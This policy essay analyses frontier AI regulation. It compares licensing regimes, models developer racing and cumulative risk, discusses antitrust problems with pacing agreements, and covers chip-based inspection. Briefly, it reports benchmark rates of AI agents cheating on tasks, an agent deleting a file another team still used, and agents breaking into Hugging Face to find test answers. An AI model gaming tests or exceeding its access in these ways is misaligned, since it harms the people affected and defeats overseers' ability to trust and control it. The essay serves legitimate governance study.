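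A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, and perhaps to recommend more precautions than a model needs. But developers would choose their own verifiers, which would also give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Any audit that the client pays for has the same conflict of interest.

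The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few small organisations would accept the work if a single mistake could lead to a billion-dollar claim. But with this protection, the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence.

A market for verifiers also needs enough buyers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers. The US government uses private assessors to check cloud-computing services because there are too many for it to check itself, and Khan doubts that this reason applies to five companies. If five verifiers served five developers, each verifier might have only one client and could go out of business if that client left.

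Khan suggests that government staff might be able to start sooner than licensed verifiers and would be more independent. Their main disadvantage is pay, since a public agency has to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. One solution is for government staff to run the tests that require classified knowledge of weapons, and for licensed verifiers to examine company practices.

Aviation, Amodei's preferred model, shows why delegation needs close supervision. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the FAA's control over this arrangement.

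### Five regimes compared

Of the American regimes compared here, only the White House accord of September 29, 2026 has taken effect. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk of SpaceX. Its four voluntary steps for companies include adopting internal controls, having an independent auditor assess them, and setting up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord covers protection against unintended access to systems.

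Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. An auditor's report could embarrass a company, but the accord creates no legal penalty for ignoring it. The board members who read the report also answer to shareholders, who may profit from an early release. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a broad duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. By mid-September nobody had published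 the bill's text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have.

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

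| Regime | Main duties | Who checks | Who enforces | Outside power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, audit, board committee | Outside auditor | No legal enforcer | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework, incident reports, yearly audit; verification for the largest developers | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Department, US Attorney General and participating states | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
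| Senate draft | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Federal government, with appeal to a court |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Tests for four risks, security, incident reports | Government agency or authorised private bodies | Federal government | Federal government, for the four risks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the riskiest models, evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Developer; the Commission can also evaluate | European Commission | European Commission |

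All five concentrate on safety, checking and accountability, and all but the accord include some power to stop a model. None has a mechanism for sharing AI's gains. Tinbergen's rule suggests that sharing them needs separate instruments, such as taxes.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the American proposals, but its safety standard is looser than it first appears. A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple count of lives, a model that would save 12,000 people a year would pass even if it had a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing a million, because the expected deaths are only 10,000 a year. The standard weighs benefits against risk without requiring a minimum level of safety, so a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a very high risk.

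The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending". Courts would have to decide whether a dangerous ability found in testing is enough to meet that definition. The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper models below the thresholds gained dangerous abilities, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

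The fines are heavier than California's because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. For the imaginary developer that earned an extra $20 million by releasing a model a month early, the maximum fine for one violation over 30 days would be $30 million. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the expected cost is

0.5 × $30 million = $15 million,

so the early release would still pay, though only just. Disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

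Whistleblower protections seem to have been dropped during the drafting of the FRONTIER Act. The act grew out of a wider discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which included such protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill lists none. The protections would be worth restoring because whistleblowers can report neglected work that tests don't measure.

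Neither congressional effort has much time left. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Building the parts in the right order

OpenAI published a federal blueprint on June 2, 2026. It calls on Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws as national law and override state laws on the same risks. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and prepare society for attacks and accidents.

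The blueprint reflects what has been politically possible so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

Khan argues that the duties in the blueprint have to be put in place in sequence, because many of its parts depend on others that do not exist yet. Audits need qualified auditors, who need agreed standards, which need reliable ways to measure the risks. There is no accepted method for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Congress can override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but developing ways to measure these risks may take years of research.

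If Congress does the easy part first, the state laws could disappear before anything replaces them. The FRONTIER Act's own deadlines show how long the wait could be. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence to hire one. If licensing took six months, the wait would be

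6 + 6 + 12 = 24 months.

The first report could take another six months, so a law signed in July 2027 might not produce one until January 2030. Duties to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit would start a year after enactment, but that would still leave a gap if the override of state law began immediately. Settling definitions can cause further delay. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

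Khan considers published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection relatively easy to legislate, because Congress can copy existing examples. Congress could start with these, fund testing staff and try out the evaluation methods before making them binding. It could also delay the override of state law until an independent body, such as the Government Accountability Office, confirmed that the federal system was working. This delay is politically difficult, because companies may support a federal law mainly to escape the state ones, and a delayed override offers them less.

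The blueprint would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but give it no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. For example, if it could evaluate eight models a year and developers submitted twelve, four would be released without a completed evaluation.

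This default also affects whether developers want the agency to be well funded. A developer that dislikes evaluations gains from Congress underfunding CAISI if a missed deadline means automatic permission, but has a reason to lobby for more staff if it means a delay. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would limit the harm to developers without granting permission because the agency is short of staff.

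OpenAI also wants CAISI to work with developers on its methods. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise but warns that whoever designs a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI should therefore publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision for itself.

### A single point of failure

Several safeguards provide less protection than they seem to if all of them depend on the same component. Suppose a developer, a verifier and a government agency each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all three miss it is

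0.2^3 = 0.8%.

If all three use the same benchmark, and there is a 10% chance that the benchmark cannot detect the danger at all, the figure rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%.

Adding a fourth checker with the same benchmark would barely help, because the total cannot fall below 10%. A regime therefore needs some evaluators who choose their own methods, even if this makes their results harder to compare. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by letting each verifier propose its own benchmarks.

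The bill is more fragile when officials must decide whether to restrict a model. According to the Trahan summary, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. This would prevent them from improvising with trade law, as they did in June 2026. The orders would also have limits that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

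But a verifier that found an imminent danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary might then fail to act because of a mistake, industry pressure or a friendship with the developer's owner, and no other federal official could act on the same grounds. States would still have their general laws, but they could not fill the gap by imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk reporting or audits.

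State attorneys general provide a partial backup, since they can opt in to receive reports and sue over violations. However, a suit by the US Attorney General would pause or prevent state suits over the same violations, so a weak federal case could hold up a stronger state one.

Congress could keep the limits on emergency orders but add a second way to obtain one, so that the Secretary could not block a response by doing nothing. If the Secretary did not answer a verifier's referral within, say, five days, the verifier or a state attorney general could ask a federal court for a temporary order. The court would apply the same definition of imminent risk and the same expiry dates, so the developer would face no broader power than before.

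## Holding several developers to the same rules

Rules that work well for one developer can fail when there are several. A developer that delays a release to repair a safeguard may lose customers to a rival that does not, so how careful it is willing to be depends on what it expects the others to do. Risks also add up across companies, and one careless developer can account for most of the total. A national regulator also cannot reach some developers because they work in other countries.

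### Why each developer prefers to race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the example below, developers A and B can each slow down to improve safety or race ahead. The numbers are invented, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

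| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, but would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

A penalty for racing changes the outcome if it exceeds 1 point. With a penalty of 1.5, racing yields 2.5 against a slow rival and 0.5 against a racing one, so slowing is better in both cases. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. It also has to apply to both companies. If only A faced it, A would slow, B would race, and A would get 1 instead of the 2 it had with no rule. Even a developer that favours regulation therefore has a reason to oppose rules that exempt its rivals.

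A verified promise can do the work of a penalty if the race lasts long enough. Treat the payoffs as monthly, and let each developer promise to slow for as long as the other does. Keeping the promise for a year is worth 12 × 3 = 36. A developer that cheats for two months before inspectors notice gets 4 a month until then and 2 a month afterwards, when both are racing:

2 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 28.

If inspectors take eight months to notice, cheating yields 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40 over the year, compared with 36 for complying. The two yield the same if detection takes six months. A developer also gains by cheating shortly before an agreement expires, because its rival has too little time left to retaliate, so an agreement with a fixed end date needs a penalty as well.

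*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's or a country's own interest. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the risk of disaster is high enough to lower each 4 in the table to, say, 2.5, each developer prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. Each would then slow without the threat of a penalty, as long as it was confident that the other would too.

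*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race between two firms in which further progress raises profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month of progress would raise future profits by 5% but carry a 6% chance of disaster, a firm would rather stop, provided its rival also stops. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

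Four AI developers have weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A researcher at the institute told Krishan (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026) that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own but would now consider it only if competitors did the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their commitments.

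A company that sincerely wanted all developers to stop together would promise to stop if the others did, but so would a company that meant to race and wanted to sound cooperative. Inspection alone might be enough to get the first company to stop. The second would also need to fear a penalty or retaliation from its rivals. Since outsiders cannot tell the two apart, a regulator should plan for the second.

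### More teams and better-informed rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out a model of a race among any number of teams, which they published as a journal article in 2016. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
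- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

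s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team's own carelessness matters to it only if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and his co-authors consider give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
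| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row, and so does giving teams information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. If its lead is large, it can take full precautions. If its lead is small, it cuts precautions until the runner-up would no longer gain by taking even greater risks.

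Neither result holds in every case. When µ is 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

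Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it among five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. This is another reason for developers to agree early to share their gains, because a company with a claim on the winner's profits loses less by coming second.

The percentages describe an artificial contest with one winner, one safety choice and no regulator, so their direction is more informative than their size. People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's previous move. A regulator that watches only the leading developer may therefore miss the one with the most reason to compromise on safety.

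### What disclosure does in a race

In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so the result about information doesn't necessarily count against transparency laws. A developer can publish how it protects its weights or handles incidents without revealing much about its capabilities. But some safety warnings also reveal technical progress, such as a finding that an AI system can break into banks.

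*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. Its example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In the model, a developer with proof of a danger decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders repair the flaw, but a rival may infer that the developer is ahead and speed up. The most advanced developers in the model have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often.

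Rewarding developers for warnings can also make their rivals more likely to speed up. Over a wide range in Ding's model, doubling what a developer gains from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one prompts the rival to speed up, so the overall chance of acceleration quadruples. But if a developer's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings make everyone safer on balance, because otherwise it would not have issued them. A confidential channel can sharply reduce the chance that each public warning speeds up the rival.

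Ding accepts that nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that rumours of progress affect developers' plans. OpenAI has said that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms will both stop before the risk gets too high if each can immediately see when the other stops. If that news travels very slowly, they may race until a disaster occurs, because neither expects the other to respond in time. Somewhat faster news can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, since each may wait for the other to stop first.

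These models suggest that a developer should publish its precautions, its overall conclusions about risk and whether it has paused, but give details of capabilities and research methods to a regulator in confidence. The drawback is that outside experts cannot examine the evidence behind the conclusions, a problem METR encountered at Anthropic.

### Small risks that add up

Even if every developer obeys the same limit, the limit does not cap the total risk. If ten developers each have an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is

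1 − 0.9999^10 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000 a year.

If ten developers each pose a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 100 over ten years. To keep the yearly total at 1 in 10,000, each of the ten would have to stay below about 1 in 100,000. If an eleventh developer joined, the others would have to become slightly safer or the public would have to accept more risk. A regulator could set a total and divide it among the developers, but it would then have to decide whether newcomers get a share and whether a company with more useful models deserves a larger one.

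The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers copy one another's methods. If all ten models had the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would then be lower than 1 in 1,000, but several could happen at once, with no sound model to replace the faulty ones.

One bad performer can also swamp the rest. If nine developers stay at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth has a risk of 1 in 100, the total is

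1 − 0.9999^9 × 0.99 ≈ 1.1%.

Bringing the tenth company's risk down to the common limit would cut the combined risk to 0.1%, whereas making the nine careful companies ten times safer would lower it only to about 1.0%.

### How far developers differ on common tests

Finding the worst performer requires giving every developer's models the same tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched a public record of how models behave on 17 benchmarks that it runs itself. One of these, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another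 team was still using.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, such as their safety frameworks, governance and plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The table shows both sets of results for four of the developers that Gray Swan and the institute have each assessed:

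| Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | Institute's grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | C |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 50.9% | F |

The worst of these models cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Even the best, at a rate of 0.8% per task, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks with similar temptations. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

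Google's three models differ more from one another than Google's best model does from OpenAI's. A company-wide licence would hide that variation, so a regulator would have to test each model. Under a limit of 5%, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass and all three of Google's models in the table would fail. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. A regulator would need to do the same, or developers could train their models to pass.

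Cheating on office tasks is only indirect evidence about catastrophes, but it is relevant because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. A low cheating rate now also doesn't prove that a developer was careful earlier. The institute published its grades in early July, before OpenAI disclosed that break-in, and Gray Swan tested a model that OpenAI released four months later.

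The other failing grades went to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. On the institute's numerical scale, DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Anthropic scored 2.66, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest law. The European Commission could not yet enforce that law's duties for general-purpose models when the grades were published, so the next edition will be a fairer test of what regulation achieves.

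Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he would not speculate on whether the top three score well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest. If money and experience are the cause, the weakest developers would find a common standard hardest to meet, and regulators might have to help them as well as penalize them.

### The pacing statements of 2026

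Common standards for each model would not control how quickly the whole industry moves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of several frontier developers warn that AI systems may soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They note that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

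More than 1,200 people signed the statement, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were not asking anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

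On September 3, five state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The developers would negotiate the framework together, and independent third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

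In an essay later that month, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help developers coordinate, and that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reconstructs this sequence.

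The exchange showed willingness to cooperate but didn't settle the hard parts of an agreement. An enforceable agreement would have to define what counts as slowing down, for example a limit on the size of training runs or on how much research AI systems do unsupervised, and establish who decides when the limit applies and when it ends. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in embedded evaluators, who could help verify compliance, but only at companies that give them access.

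### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, and they want an injunction and treble damages (three times their loss).

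The complaint cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Stan quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. It also cites the discussion of a waiver to argue that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and went ahead anyway. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

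The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that the companies agreed to slow down at all. Each company may lawfully decide on its own to move more slowly, and their several weeks of joint work could have been about test methods or security rather than speed. The plaintiffs would also need to show that the agreement left customers with worse products than they would otherwise have had.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. The legislators' request for a pacing framework gives the companies less protection. A state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts the policy as its own and actively supervises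 it. A letter from five legislators does not meet either condition.

Two months later, Public Citizen and its allies sued the same four developers, along with Meta, for refusing to stop. The four still face the earlier lawsuit for allegedly slowing down together.

### Does cooperation need an exemption?

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking about their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it. An agreement on how to test models for biological risks would probably be easy to defend, because developers could still compete on everything else. But an agreement not to release more capable models for six months would restrict competition directly.

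Supporters of an antitrust exemption can cite *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. It might also reject that defense from developers that slowed down together to prevent a catastrophe, even if they were sincere.

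Damages could also discourage lawful cooperation. If 10 million people paid $20 a month and a court found that a slowdown had reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%, the loss would be $10 million a month. Treble damages would be $360 million a year.

Opponents fear that companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect their profits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about an exemption. Almost none wanted Congress to write one. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another feared that a statute would soon be out of date.

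The most common view among these experts was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the department answers in a "business review letter". Such a letter would be quick to adapt, but it would not stop private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* from suing. Guidance is therefore enough for talks about testing and security, where the legal risk is already small, but it would give much less protection to an agreement on pace.

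A better way to limit the pace of development is for government to regulate the developers directly, as another of the Chamber's experts recommended. If a statute or regulator sets the limit, companies can obey it without any agreement among themselves. Officials who answer to voters would then decide how much progress to give up. Until such a law exists, a temporary exemption could cover pacing agreements that the companies publish and a government body approves and supervises, as long as the companies exchange no information about prices or customers.

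### Developers beyond the regime's reach

An American law could bind every developer in the United States and still leave others free to race. This is the usual objection to slowing down, and it is strongest for China, where developers also publish open-weight models that nobody can recall. Three kinds of instrument can extend a regime's reach, though none of them covers everything:

| Instrument | Foreign model sold online | Foreign open-weight model | Foreign model used only internally |
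|---|---|---|---|
| Compute controls | Can slow or prevent training | Can slow or prevent training, but do not affect published copies | Can slow or prevent training |
| Market access rules | Can require the same tests as for domestic models | Reach companies that host it, but not private downloads | No effect |
| Mutual inspection | Can check agreed limits on training | Can check limits before publication | Can check limits if inspectors can enter the data centre |

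**Compute controls** work because frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each internationally controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59. He proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of chips only if it submits to oversight. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

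This gives a foreign government something to gain from joining, whereas an unconditional export ban gives it only a reason to build its own chip industry. A country that succeeded would no longer need the agreement. Belfield also accepts that his proposals depend on compute remaining the main source of progress. Better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many small sites, would weaken them.

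**Market access rules** require a foreign developer to pass the same tests as a domestic one before it can sell its model. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. A developer that doesn't comply can lose its customers in the regulated market, so these rules work best on companies that earn a large share of their revenue there. A developer that gives its weights away has little revenue to lose. The regulator can still prohibit local cloud companies and app stores from offering an untested model, which would keep the model from most businesses but not from a determined criminal.

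**Mutual inspection** is the only one of the three that could support an agreed slowdown between rival states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is valued at zero, a country certain to win the race would get 85% of the value of victory on average, so it should prefer a joint pause that it values at more than that. But if it suspects that its rival will race in secret, it may expect to lose by pausing.

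Inspectors would not need to read anyone's code to detect a large secret training run. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number, keeping a register of who holds it and auditing the register at random. If 1% of a country's registered chips had gone missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Another method is to send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running undeclared work. The inspector learns nothing about the content of that work, which is important because neither the United States nor China would give the other's inspectors access to its model weights.

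Neither check would find chips that were never registered, including smuggled chips and chips made in a secret factory. Inspectors would have to look for those indirectly, for example by searching for data centres that use unusual amounts of electricity. They would also have to catch cheating quickly. In the payoff example, a promise to slow for a year held only if inspectors could detect cheating within six months, and the most capable systems take months to train. Yearly visits would be too slow, so an agreement would need continuous reports from data centres and the right to inspect a suspicious site within days.
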